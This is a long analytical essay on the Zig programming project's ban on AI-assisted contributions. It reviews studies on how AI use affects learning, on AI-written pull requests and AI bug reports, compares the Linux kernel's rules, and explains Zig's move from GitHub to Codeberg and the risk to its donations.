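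Robles and German call Zig's essay the clearest account of why AI is a particular problem with newcomers, but note that Zig's rule applies to everyone. Five of the projects they studied have an exemption for trusted contributors like the one a Ziggit member proposed for Zig. LLVM and five others instead protect tasks meant for beginners. LLVM forbids using AI on issues marked "good first issue", so that newcomers can learn from them, and allows it elsewhere under its general rule.

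### Education as a goal in itself

The other reason Kelley cares who learns is that the Zig Software Foundation's mission statement includes an educational goal. He said that everyone on the project is trying to become a better programmer, and that people who send AI pull requests work against this.

This reason differs from contributor poker, in which teaching newcomers is worthwhile only if they come back to use what they learned. Kelley said that reviews also help contributors who take their skills elsewhere, for instance by improving their résumés. For a charity with an educational mission, that is a benefit even if they never contribute to Zig again. It could justify spending three hours on someone who writes a first patch by hand and then leaves.

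The same argument justifies refusing people who only pass messages between a reviewer and a chatbot. It is less convincing against someone who asks an LLM to explain part of the compiler and then writes the patch alone, because that person may be learning a great deal. The strength of the educational argument therefore depends on whether AI users learn less. The mission statement also commits ZSF to supporting a diverse, international community of Zig programmers, some of whom will use LLMs.

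### The people who stayed

Cro's two examples of successful bets are Ryan Liptak and Frank Denis. Liptak's work lets Zig compile Windows resource scripts, which give a program its icon, among other things. Denis worked on the cryptography in Zig's standard library, and Cro says he wouldn't know how to begin putting a monetary value on that work.

Liptak joined the core team seven weeks after Cro's essay appeared. Kelley announced in *Welcoming Our Newest Core Team Members* on 16 June 2026 that Liptak, Ali Cheraghi, Justus Klausecker, Casey Banner and Pavel Verigo had accepted invitations. All five had been active contributors, and they may now review and merge pull requests themselves. They are next in line for paid contracts, but ZSF doesn't have the money yet, so finding good people has not been enough to remove the bottleneck.

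Kelley wrote that he has chosen core team members only from active contributors, and that this works much better than the tech industry's job interviews because the candidates have already shown what they can do. It has also produced an all-male team. He was unsure what to do about this, and called choosing from contributors his only trick.

Earlier members also contributed to Zig before joining the core team. Matthew Lugg began contributing in early 2023 and was on the team by February 2024, when the Zig Software Foundation's *Matthew Lugg Joins the Core Zig Team* (2024) called the announcement long overdue. Jacob Young had already made major contributions to the compiler when he joined, according to the Zig Software Foundation's *Jacob Young Joins the Core Zig Team* (2023).

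Alex Rønne Petersen, who joined in October 2024, is the best example of a contributor who eased the shortage of reviewers. In *Core Team Member Spotlight* (2026), Kelley credits him with working steadily through the growing queue of pull requests. Largely thanks to him, ZSF went from offering ready-made downloads of Zig for 12 combinations of processor and operating system shortly before he joined to 26 in version 0.16.0. But Petersen had previously worked on Mono, an open-source version of Microsoft's .NET platform, at Xamarin and Microsoft, so Zig benefited at least as much from noticing an experienced engineer as from teaching him.

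These careers show that V can be very large. They are little help in estimating p, because the team names only the bets it won. An estimate would require knowing how many people sent a first pull request, how much review each received and how many came back, and ZSF hasn't published those figures. The examples also don't show that LLM users are worse bets, since several of these people became established before LLMs could write useful patches to a compiler.

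Mitchell Hashimoto is a partial counterexample to Kelley's "always". He wrote in *Pledging $300,000 to the Zig Software Foundation* (Hashimoto, 2024) that he had made a few dozen code contributions to Zig since early 2022. In *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation* (Hashimoto, 2026), he says he now uses AI heavily, though he respects the ban. Someone who uses AI can evidently be someone who stays. But he may have written those contributions without AI, so his case doesn't show that a newcomer who starts with AI will learn the codebase as he did.

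### Whether newcomers who use AI learn less

The most relevant experiment is by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software engineers, mostly junior, to write two features with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could have been chance.

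Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Seven participants asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and another four, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, averaged 24%. This last group came closest to what Kelley describes, where a contributor passes each of the reviewer's comments to a chatbot. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so weaker programmers may have relied on the AI more.

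Other experiments also found that the effect depends on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant. On a later test without the assistant, those participants scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and they kept most of the gain a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help made people worse at working alone afterwards, mainly if they had asked for solutions rather than hints.

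These results support Kelley's complaint about people who hand the whole task to an LLM. They contradict his broader claim that AI users learn nothing, and they support the critics who say an LLM can help someone understand unfamiliar code.

They also help explain why a reviewer can't tell from a patch which of the two kinds of user wrote it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and predictions based on their assisted work overestimated how well they would do alone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one of them is learning, and that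 testing them without AI helps to tell them apart. Zig's ban makes every first pull request a test of this kind, but nobody watches whether contributors use AI to write it.

Xing and colleagues interviewed mentors about their experience of this. One mentor accepted an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. A newcomer told another mentor that they could send no more pull requests until their AI allowance renewed. Mentors said they were spending less time teaching and more time checking, and one organisation left the programme because it could no longer cope. These accounts are close to Kelley's and come from many projects, though mentors with bad experiences may have been keener to talk. Xing and colleagues interviewed no newcomers, so the claims about how much newcomers learn are the mentors'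 impressions.

### Whether they stay

There is much less evidence about whether newcomers who use AI keep contributing. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared pull requests made with and without AI in the same projects. People who used AI were slightly more likely to be newcomers, and the vast majority had no established share of the project's code. But among contributors with an established share, those with the largest shares used AI more. Kelley's two categories don't fit that pattern well, since some of the heaviest users stayed. The comparison doesn't show whether those users relied on AI when they started.

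Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek (2026), in *Augmentation with Dilution*, estimated that newcomer participation fell by 3.7 percentage points immediately after projects adopted AI coding agents, as reported in Vaughan's *The Agent Ecosystem Impact Report* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether participation falls. Even if it does, the finding concerns how newcomers fare when a project adopts AI, whereas Zig's maintainers need to know how a newcomer who uses AI will turn out.

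*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) leaves open whether people who contribute with AI keep contributing and eventually become maintainers. To answer the question, researchers would have to follow newcomers with similar experience, some using AI and some not, for at least the year or so that Lugg took to join Zig's core team. Zig cannot provide that comparison because it bans the LLM users it catches and doesn't know who the others are.

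## Whether AI-written contributions are as bad as Kelley says

Kelley said in *Zig 2026* that the AI contributions Zig receives are "invariably garbage" and have "no value whatsoever". Cro claims less in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*. He writes that most LLM-based contributions to Zig came from people misusing the tool, and that the team doesn't think this is all AI can do. Neither man says AI cannot write good systems code. When the interviewer asked whether LLMs struggle with Zig, Kelley replied that he hadn't tried it much but understood that it was "actually just fine".

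These positions are compatible. An LLM might write excellent code for an expert even if most people who use one to send patches to Zig don't know enough to direct it or notice its mistakes. Kelley is describing the patches Zig receives, so evidence that AI can write good code doesn't refute him. But "invariably" is too strong, because he thinks some AI-written work has got into Zig, which means his reviewers found it good enough to merge.

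### Bad patches are easier to notice

Of the AI patches that Cro describes, only the ones that didn't compile are clearly broken. A first pull request of 10,000 lines might work, but checking it would take a reviewer a very long time. Some contributors sent plausible patches and passed on a chatbot's replies. Their code may also have been usable, but the team gave up on those patches because nobody could vouch for the code.

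The team's experience is also a biased sample, because reviewers are likely to mistake a good AI-written patch for human work. Suppose, for illustration, that LLM users send Zig 100 patches, of which 40 are good. If reviewers recognise 50 of the 60 bad patches as AI work but only two of the 40 good ones, then about 96% of the AI patches they recognise are bad, compared with 60% of all 100.

The largest study of such patches has the same limitation. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests whose title or label mentioned slop or AI spam, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. Maintainers had rarely merged them, but that is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because maintainers often use these terms to mark AI work they don't want.

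The study is more useful for describing the unwanted patches. The median patch added 33 lines, and only about one in twenty added more than 1,250, so Zig's 10,000-line submissions are extreme cases. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, which fits Kelley's complaint that the flow was relentless. Only 14% of the senders disclosed that they had used AI, so nobody can say which models wrote most of the patches. Most maintainers gave no reason, and some wrote only that the code looked like AI, so a few of the patches may be human work.

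Reviewers can fail to recognize AI-written code when it is bad as well as when it is good. Sasha Levin, a maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), submitted a patch for version 6.15 without disclosing that an LLM had written all of it. The patch worked and passed review, but it slowed the kernel. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still makes the final decisions about the kernel, admitted that the patch had not been properly reviewed, partly because it wasn't labeled as AI-written.

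*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale. By its measure, pull requests from coding agents (LLM-based programs that edit code and submit changes) contained nearly twice as much redundant code as human ones. The agents tended to write new code where the project already had code for the job, yet reviewers made fewer negative comments on their work. Redundant code can pass the tests, but it matters for a project that wants to keep its code small and maintain it for fifty years.

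Reviewers may also judge the same code more harshly once they suspect AI wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 programmers, and 65% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, against 19% for a human one. But in an experiment the paper describes, 385 developers judged code labelled as human or AI work, and the label had no clear effect on what they accepted.

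### How often maintainers accept AI-written code

Researchers can avoid relying on what reviewers notice by starting from pull requests that openly come from coding agents. *AIDev* (2026) is a dataset of 932,791 such pull requests from 116,211 GitHub projects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines the 9,799 of these that were made to well-known projects and had at least one human comment and a final decision. Maintainers had merged 63% of them.

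| Agent | Pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 3,989 | 71% |
| Cursor | 788 | 71% |
| Claude Code | 213 | 61% |
| Copilot | 1,429 | 59% |
| Devin | 3,380 | 54% |

Peralta and colleagues then read 353 of the rejected pull requests. In 36% of them the agent had clearly failed, for example by breaking tests. Another 31% were rejected for reasons such as duplicating other work or going stale, and the rest showed no reason for the rejection. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79% were merged without any visible round of corrections, so "garbage" is a poor description of this code.

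But these pull requests differ from the ones Zig receives. Many come from a project's own developers, who know the code and choose tasks that suit the agent. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the one who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. A high merge rate among people approving their own agents' work is therefore weak evidence that strangers' patches to a compiler would be worth merging.

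Pull requests can also be merged without review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests in the dataset received no review, and that other AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. This may have been temporary. In the sample that Agarwal and colleagues followed over time, the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for human-written pull requests.

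The evidence on review effort, which matters more to Zig, is inconsistent. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent pull requests drew less discussion than human ones and that maintainers merged them several times faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging but more comments, and Devin's changes drew the most discussion. Some of the difference may come from how researchers count comments, since automated tools post them too. Agarwal and colleagues' result on how often agent work gets an independent review reversed when they changed whether the person who started the agent counted as a reviewer.

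Zig would benefit if reviewers could tell in advance which AI patches would take little time. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how many comments a pull request would draw and how long it would take to merge. They used what a maintainer can see when it arrives, such as its description and size, but this explained only a modest part of either outcome. That supports Kelley's view that his team would have to do a lot of judging to admit only the good AI contributions.

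METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, avoided several of these problems in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The patches were attempts to fix real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades solutions with automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. That allowance was large, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches they reviewed, all of which their projects had once merged.

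Some of the refused patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Kelley and Cro make a similar complaint about patches that pass CI without being good. The test was harder because each model had a single attempt and could not respond to feedback, but the issues themselves were fairly easy, since the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.

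All of these measurements are old. METR tested GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the newest of which dates from September 2025. Peralta and colleagues had finished their analysis by January 2026, and their data record the agent but not the model it used. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since then. According to OpenNET's *Благодаря AI для включения в ядро Linux стали присылать на 20% больше* (2026), Torvalds said in May 2026 that AI tools had become good enough for many developers over the previous few months. Kelley gave his interview by mid-April, so he was mostly describing patches from before or during this improvement.

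### Bugs that AI finds

AI's record is strongest in finding bugs, and Zig's rule is unusually strict here. It bans even a hand-written report if an LLM found the bug. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026), AI has brought open-source maintainers more reports of genuine bugs as well as more junk reports. A single Firefox release in April fixed 423 security bugs, and Chrome's developers found and fixed 1,072 bugs in June.

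Many AI bug reports describe real bugs. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) took 100 bugs that AI reviewers had recently reported in the kernel and had AI agents try to write a program that triggers each one. The agents succeeded for 49. Kernel maintainers answered 35 of the resulting reports and confirmed 34.

The other 51 bugs may also have been real, since the same agents reproduced only 64 of 100 bugs already known to be real. If the AI-reported bugs were about as hard to reproduce, and every working reproducer showed a real bug, then roughly three-quarters of the reports (49 ÷ 64) were correct. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the reports were far from "invariably garbage".

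A maintainer still has to deal with the remaining quarter. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, describes an AI reviewer that finds real kernel bugs but also reports false ones based on made-up details of how a processor works. Such a report is close enough to the truth that an expert has to spend time disproving it, and Tabba thinks this is worse than missing a bug. Tux Machines' *Slop Versus Free Software and Free Software Combatting Slop* (2026) recounts a talk in which Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, described a stream of worthless AI reports, but also flaws that LLMs had found and other tools had missed.

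Correct reports take time to handle too. The Linux kernel has far more developers than Zig, but its security mailing list still became "unmanageable" earlier in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*, and the flood of reports is pushing the project to drop drivers for old hardware that hardly anyone uses. According to OpenNET, Torvalds said in May that such floods burn out small teams and lone maintainers, especially when the senders haven't checked their reports and can't answer questions about them.

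A small team could therefore reasonably limit AI bug reports even if most of them were correct. Zig's team already took more than a year on average to close an issue in 2025, and it would have to handle thousands of new reports with the same number of people. But banning all of them could keep the team from learning about serious flaws and fixing those first. Attackers could still find those flaws, because Zig's code is public and the code of conduct won't stop them from searching it with an LLM.

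The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* instead puts more of the work on the person who finds a bug. An AI assistant that finds one must try to write a reproducer unless the bug is trivial, and maintainers may ignore a report without a reproducer. The assistant must also write and test a fix, and say what it could not check. A person then reviews the result and decides whether to send it.

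Zig could adopt the first half of this without accepting any AI-written code. Many compiler bugs are easy to demonstrate with a short program that crashes the compiler. If the team accepted AI-found bugs only with such a program, it could check each one in minutes and discard the invented ones. Somebody would still have to write the fix by hand, and a core team member would have to review it. The kernel's experience suggests that AI-written fixes can eventually ease that work. In November 2026 Torvalds said he had heard that BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs safely inside it, was receiving more AI fixes than AI bug reports. He added that most other areas had not reached that point.

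### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel's rule on AI-written code is almost the opposite of Zig's. At their 2025 summit, the kernel's maintainers agreed that a person must answer for every patch, that they did not want purely machine-made submissions, and that contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) describes the rule that followed with Linux 7.0. Contributors may use AI if they label the patch "Assisted-by", review the code themselves and sign it off. The sign-off certifies that they have the right to submit the code, and an AI agent may not give it.

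The Linux kernel's label for disclosing AI use failed. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried it, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used LLMs. Some people had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. In October 2026 the maintainers agreed to drop the label, and by November the request for it was gone from the documentation. Human contributors' duties remain. Zig's ban gives contributors a stronger reason to hide their AI use than the kernel's label did.

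Torvalds thinks AI tools are the wrong target. "I expect people to understand what they are doing," he wrote, and he compared a ban on AI to a ban on compilers. But at the October summit he blamed the growing number of bad patches on people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the tools. He advised maintainers to give those people low priority and said it was time to make contributing harder for newcomers. His diagnosis is very close to Cro's "misuse of the tool", but his remedy is milder than Zig's ban.

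Arnd Bergmann, a kernel developer, has expressed an idea similar to contributor poker. When another developer half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" label, Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. So even in a project that accepts AI, a reviewer may prefer to teach people who write their own code.

Torvalds has also used AI on the kernel himself. In October 2026 he published eight patches, written with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, that let several threads read the same file with less waiting. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* reports that one test on his laptop went from about 10 million reads per second to more than 30 million. The test was narrow and ran with some security protections switched off. The patches still had open problems and were not yet part of the kernel.

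Torvalds had another success with a bug report about code he found too obscure to follow. An LLM helped him make the code more readable, and a test program then confirmed the bug and found three more. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds "Did What I Preach", Used AI To Make Code Decipherable* notes that all of them dated from 2013, so people had overlooked them for thirteen years.

Together these cases are good evidence that AI can do useful systems programming under an expert's direction. They are much weaker evidence about contributions from strangers, because few people sending their first patch to Zig could do what Torvalds did. He had been trying to solve the file-reading problem since early 2024, needed about six months to set up his tools so that they stopped giving him bad answers, and ends each session with a long clean-up.

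The kernel also has resources that Zig lacks. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), kernel developers have secured a budget to run several leading models on each patch and compare their answers to filter out false findings. Kelley could look for a sponsor to fund something similar, but he would first have to want his reviewers to use it.

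### Kelley's other objections to the tools

Kelley has little experience with AI coding. In the interview, he described one private call in which his friend Richard Feldman, who created the programming language Roc, showed him how to use AI in the code editor Zed. Kelley tried it and found the technology "fundamentally interesting". He also acknowledged that Mitchell Hashimoto uses AI extensively to write Zig code for Ghostty, and that another programmer reports success with a tool that makes AI work better with Zig. His remaining objections are mostly about whether he would want to work this way himself.

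Kelley can be more certain of a change made by a refactoring tool than of one made by an AI agent. A refactoring tool follows fixed rules, so when he uses one to rename a variable, he can save the change without looking at it. If an AI agent renames the variable, he has to read everything it changed, which takes much longer. He would like a tool that could use the compiler's information about the program to make changes of 10,000 lines, and that he could trust as he trusts the refactoring tool.

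Better models would make mistakes rarer but would not give him this guarantee, so his objection still holds for renaming. But it applies narrowly, because no refactoring tool can design a feature or fix an unfamiliar bug, and someone has to review a person's work on these tasks too. An AI agent can also run the refactoring tool instead of editing the text itself, and then Kelley would only need to check the command.

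Kelley also dislikes hearing that AI code works "surprisingly well". He wants "uncompromising perfection" and said he doesn't want to be "surprised by the absence of a bug". This complaint should weaken as models improve and people have less reason to be surprised. His demand for perfection will remain, but it is hard to reconcile with the ban on AI bug-finding. A team that wants perfect software should want to hear about every real bug, including the kind that people miss, such as Torvalds's three bugs from 2013.

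Better models would not make the work more interesting to Kelley either. He likes reading about projects that forced someone to learn, and is uninspired by accounts of which chatbot someone tried. He expects that people will always write code because it is fun. That is a good reason for him and his contributors to keep writing code by hand, even if an LLM could do the job perfectly, but it is not a reason to think that the LLM's code is bad.

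Kelley objects most to who controls the technology. He said that about four companies have total control over the models, and that some people pay them $300 a month. He programs on his own computer with his own electricity, and he called it "an insane proposition" to give that up for closed software that runs on someone else's machine. He is consistent about this, and told his JetBrains interviewer that he had never used the company's products because they are closed source.

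This objection doesn't depend on how good the models are. If anything, a programmer who relies on a better model has more to lose when its owner raises the price or withdraws it. Programmers could avoid the dependence Kelley objects to by downloading a capable model and running it themselves. Such models exist, though the best ones need expensive hardware. Zig's rule makes no exception for them, so a programmer can't submit a patch written with an LLM even if it ran on their own computer.

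## Why and how Zig moved from GitHub to Codeberg

Kelley said in *Zig 2026* that Zig left GitHub because it "simply stopped working". The team no longer got results from its CI, so it moved to Codeberg, where CI worked.

The announcement he wrote for Zig at the time, on 26 November 2025, was longer and angrier. He complained that GitHub's pages had become slow and often broke, that its engineering culture had "rotted", and that it was pushing AI on its users. He had expected a decline since Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, and had privately hoped for five good years first. He also mentioned GitHub's relationship with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, but said he was putting it aside.

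Kelley put CI first in both the post, where he introduced the CI failures with "most importantly", and the interview, where he called a working CI server "the highest priority". But CI alone doesn't explain why he left, because a project can keep its code on GitHub and have another service run its tests. He could also have bought more test machines. CI and the website took only about 3% of ZSF's spending in 2024, so he could have afforded to double that budget, but he called buying more machines "wasting donation money" to work around GitHub's failings. The CI failures forced him to act, and his low opinion of GitHub and its owner helps explain why he chose to leave.

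Kelley had decided to leave GitHub well before he announced the move. TechFinitive's *Goodbye GitHub* quotes an August 2025 comment by Matthew Lugg of the core team, who said that Zig had decided to migrate because GitHub was "a rapidly sinking ship". Hönig's *Zig turns its back on GitHub*, however, describes Kelley as losing patience on 26 November.

Many users on the Zig forum Ziggit supported the move but disliked how Kelley announced it. One wrote that mentioning ICE and "platform capitalism" made the decision look partly political, so readers who didn't share Kelley's politics would discount his technical points. Another pointed out that Kelley had written almost nothing about Codeberg's strengths. Kelley apologised for any harm his language had done to the Zig community, but still thought Microsoft needed criticising.

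### How the tests stopped

When someone sends a pull request, GitHub's CI service, Actions, queues a set of jobs, such as one for each kind of computer the code has to work on. Each test machine has a program called a runner, which takes a job from the queue, carries it out and reports the result.

GitHub lends machines to projects that need them, but Zig also used its own. Kelley wrote in his 2025 financial report that some were in the team's homes and offices and that ZSF rented others from the hosting company Hetzner. GitHub still supplied the runner program and assigned jobs to each machine, and Zig had trouble with both.

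Kelley linked the words "inexcusable bugs" to a report about safe_sleep.sh, a short script that the GitHub Actions runner uses to wait. *GitHub Actions has Convenient Cronjobs and Horrific Timeouts* reproduces the script, which starts a counter that goes up by one each second and checks it repeatedly until it equals the number of seconds to wait.

The check fails if it misses the exact second. Suppose the script has to wait five seconds and the machine freezes when the counter is at four. If the counter is at seven when the machine resumes, it will never equal five, and the script keeps checking. GitHub's pull request *Update safe_sleep.sh for bug when scheduler is paused* describes this fault and notes that the loop could run forever, or at least until the counter overflowed and started again. The runner's machine would do no more jobs until somebody noticed.

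Even when the script worked, it wasted processing power by keeping a core busy the whole time. In *Reduce GitHub Actions runner CPU usage*, a programmer with four runners on one server found that each used nearly 10% of a core while idle. That slows other work on the machine, and a project that owns its machines also pays for the electricity.

Kelley wrote that GitHub Actions had started "vibe-scheduling" (a play on "vibe coding"), choosing jobs seemingly at random. He is the only source for this scheduling problem.

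Random scheduling can greatly delay results, because a pull request has no final result until all its jobs have finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 pull requests are waiting and each needs an hour on each of ten machines. If every machine takes them in the same order, ten pull requests have complete results after ten hours. If every machine picks at random, the machines do the same amount of work in that time, but each pull request has only a one in 1,024 chance of having finished on all ten. The chance that even one of the 20 has a complete result is about 2%.

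This explains Kelley's remark in the interview that the results simply stopped. A single stuck runner can hold up every pull request. Kelley also complained that the team could not step in by hand, for example to move an urgent job to the front of the queue. Eventually the backlog grew so long that even the main branch, the copy of the code that everyone works from, went untested. If a test then fails, the team has to search through all the untested changes to find the one responsible.

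### What GitHub did about it

The Register reported on the sleep bug in December 2025. According to Techzine's *Zig project leaves GitHub due to excessive AI*, which draws on The Register's article, a user reported the bug in April 2025. GitHub delivered a fix in August but didn't close the bug report until 1 December, five days after Kelley's post.

The August fix made the script stop once the counter had reached or passed the target, so it could no longer loop forever, but it still kept a core busy. A second fix on 11 December, *Ensure safe_sleep tries alternative approaches* (TingluoHuang, 2025), made the script first try the computer's ordinary sleep command, which uses almost no processing power, and go back to the old loop only if every alternative was missing. Both fixes took a few lines, and GitHub merged the second within hours. This supports Kelley's charge of neglect, since GitHub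 could evidently have merged such a fix in April.

Zig's users could make a similar complaint about how long their issues stay open, but Zig relies on a handful of people, while Microsoft had paid $7.5 billion for GitHub.

GitHub doesn't seem to have answered Kelley directly. TechFinitive asked Microsoft for comment but had received no reply when it published its article. The nearest thing to a reply is a December 2025 post about Actions that doesn't mention Zig. In it, GitHub (2025) explained that Actions had been running 23 million jobs a day in early 2024 and was growing too fast for its old design, so the company had rebuilt the core of the service. Since August 2025, every job had run on the new version, which was handling 71 million a day. GitHub admitted that this work had delayed improvements users had long requested, and that it was still stabilising the new system. It also promised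 to raise the quality of its open-source repositories, one of which contains the runner.

The rebuilding could be an ordinary explanation for the strange scheduling. GitHub moved the last jobs to a new and not yet stable system in August, the same month Lugg said Zig would leave. Nobody has shown that the rebuilding caused Zig's trouble, but the dates fit, and it would also explain why small bugs in the runner had to wait.

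### How much AI had to do with it

Several headlines, including Techzine's, presented AI as the main reason for the move. LeadDev's *Why Zig is moving on from GitHub* (2025) described the neglected service, GitHub Actions, as one of GitHub's "automated AI code updating tools", but Actions runs whatever tests a project gives it and is not an AI tool.

Kelley blamed AI for the neglect. He wrote that after GitHub's chief executive told people to "embrace AI or get out", Microsoft's employees had taken the hint. Two months earlier, in his financial report, he had accused GitHub of neglecting its core product because of the AI boom. Some evidence supports this. The chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, stepped down in August 2025, and according to TechFinitive, Microsoft put GitHub under its CoreAI engineering division instead of replacing him. That shows Microsoft was focused on AI, but not that Actions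 lost engineers to AI projects. GitHub says that rebuilding Actions took up much of the Actions team's time.

There is also no evidence that AI wrote the faulty script. The AI tools that checked it in December identified the problem. In an automatic review of the second fix, Copilot warned that the old loop would use 100% of a processor core. A commenter also gave the loop to Claude, which called it a textbook example of what not to do and said it would reject the code.

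The AI rule was a smaller reason. Kelley wrote that he looked forward to fewer violations "as a bonus", and he blamed GitHub's Copilot button for only some of them. If GitHub Actions had worked, he probably would not have given up the convenience of GitHub over a button. The AI boom probably made him more willing to leave, because he took it as a sign that GitHub's priorities would not change.

### Why he chose Codeberg

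Kelley gave two reasons for choosing Codeberg over GitLab, GitHub's best-known rival, or a server of his own. Codeberg is "essentially a clone of GitHub", so contributors would find issues and pull requests in much the same places. It also belongs to a German nonprofit, which he expects to be more stable than a company. He said companies are always chasing the next thing to make the next quarter more profitable, while nonprofits try to keep doing what they are doing.

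He didn't discuss the alternatives further, but users on Ziggit did. One asked about GitLab because its CI was much better than Actions. Others replied that GitLab is also a commercial business. It had also started asking new users for a credit card, because people had abused its free CI to mine cryptocurrency, and it refuses users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. Those are serious drawbacks for a project that wants bug reports from anyone. Zig could avoid them by running GitLab's software on its own server, but maintaining the server and defending it against spam and attacks would leave the team less time to work on Zig.

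Kelley's faith in nonprofits is open to question. Later in the interview he himself complained that Mozilla has "a lot of corruption" and is not on its users' side "even though it's a nonprofit". A nonprofit has no shareholders to satisfy, but its managers or members can still take it in a direction that the people who rely on it don't want.

Another advantage of Codeberg, which Kelley mentioned only in passing, is that it runs on Forgejo, an open-source program for hosting code. In his post he thanked four people from Forgejo and Codeberg who had helped Zig with the switch, and according to a reply on Ziggit, Lugg was already writing an improvement to Forgejo that would help all its users. GitHub's runner is also open source, but someone still has to review and merge each fix, and in late 2025 Forgejo's developers responded to Zig faster than GitHub did.

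### Moving the code and leaving the issues

The code was easy to move. Zig uses Git, in which every full copy of a project contains its entire history, so the team could upload its copy to Codeberg. Issues, pull requests and their discussions are stored in GitHub's own database rather than in Git, and transferring ten years of them would have been a large job. Kelley blamed the difficulty on what he called GitHub's "aggressive vendor lock-in".

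Kelley avoided the problem by transferring almost nothing. The GitHub repository became read-only at once, and the copy on Codeberg became the official one. Open issues and pull requests stayed on GitHub, where the team promised to keep reading them. To add to one, or to update a pull request to fit the current code, people had to open a new copy on Codeberg. Kelley compared this to "copy-on-write", a technique in which two programs share the same data and the computer makes a separate copy only when one of them changes it.

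New issues on Codeberg started at number 30000, which GitHub's numbers had not reached, so an old comment that mentions issue 5000 still refers only to the GitHub issue. Starting at 1 would have made all such references ambiguous, including those in the project's recorded history.

The method spared the team months of work and let it switch in a day. But it means contributors have to search two websites to find out whether somebody has already reported a bug. Zig also still depends on GitHub to keep the old discussions online, and they can matter years later, as the 2016 proposal to change the operators did.

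### The donors

Kelley's one worry about leaving was GitHub Sponsors, a service through which people make regular donations to programmers. It was ZSF's largest source of income in 2024, at about a quarter of the total. He credited Devon Zuegel, who had run the service, with making it a real source of income for thousands of developers. He wrote that GitHub had neglected Sponsors too since Zuegel left, and that he now considered it "a liability".

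Kelley asked donors to move to Every.org, a nonprofit that handles donations for other nonprofits and had brought in $90,097 in 2024. He also ended the rewards for donating through GitHub, such as being listed on Zig's home page or in its release notes, and said he was working with Every.org to offer something similar there. Donors who didn't switch could keep giving through GitHub.

That limited the danger, but some donors will always stop giving when they are asked to set up a payment again. If half the money from GitHub Sponsors had disappeared, ZSF would have lost about $85,000 a year, enough to pay for 1,400 hours of work on Zig at the contractors' rate.

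In the interview, Kelley said that putting income at risk had been "a bit spooky". Asked whether ZSF had lost money, he said it was "completely fine on that front", but he didn't give a figure or say how many sponsors had followed. ZSF could be fine even if few had, because TigerBeetle and Synadia's pledge, made the month before the move, is three times what GitHub Sponsors brought in during 2024, and Hashimoto has promised more since. But if few sponsors followed, ZSF would have exchanged many small donors for a few large ones, which would weaken its claim that it can afford to refuse any of them. Only a breakdown of income for 2025 and 2026, like the one Kelley gave for 2024, could show whether this happened.

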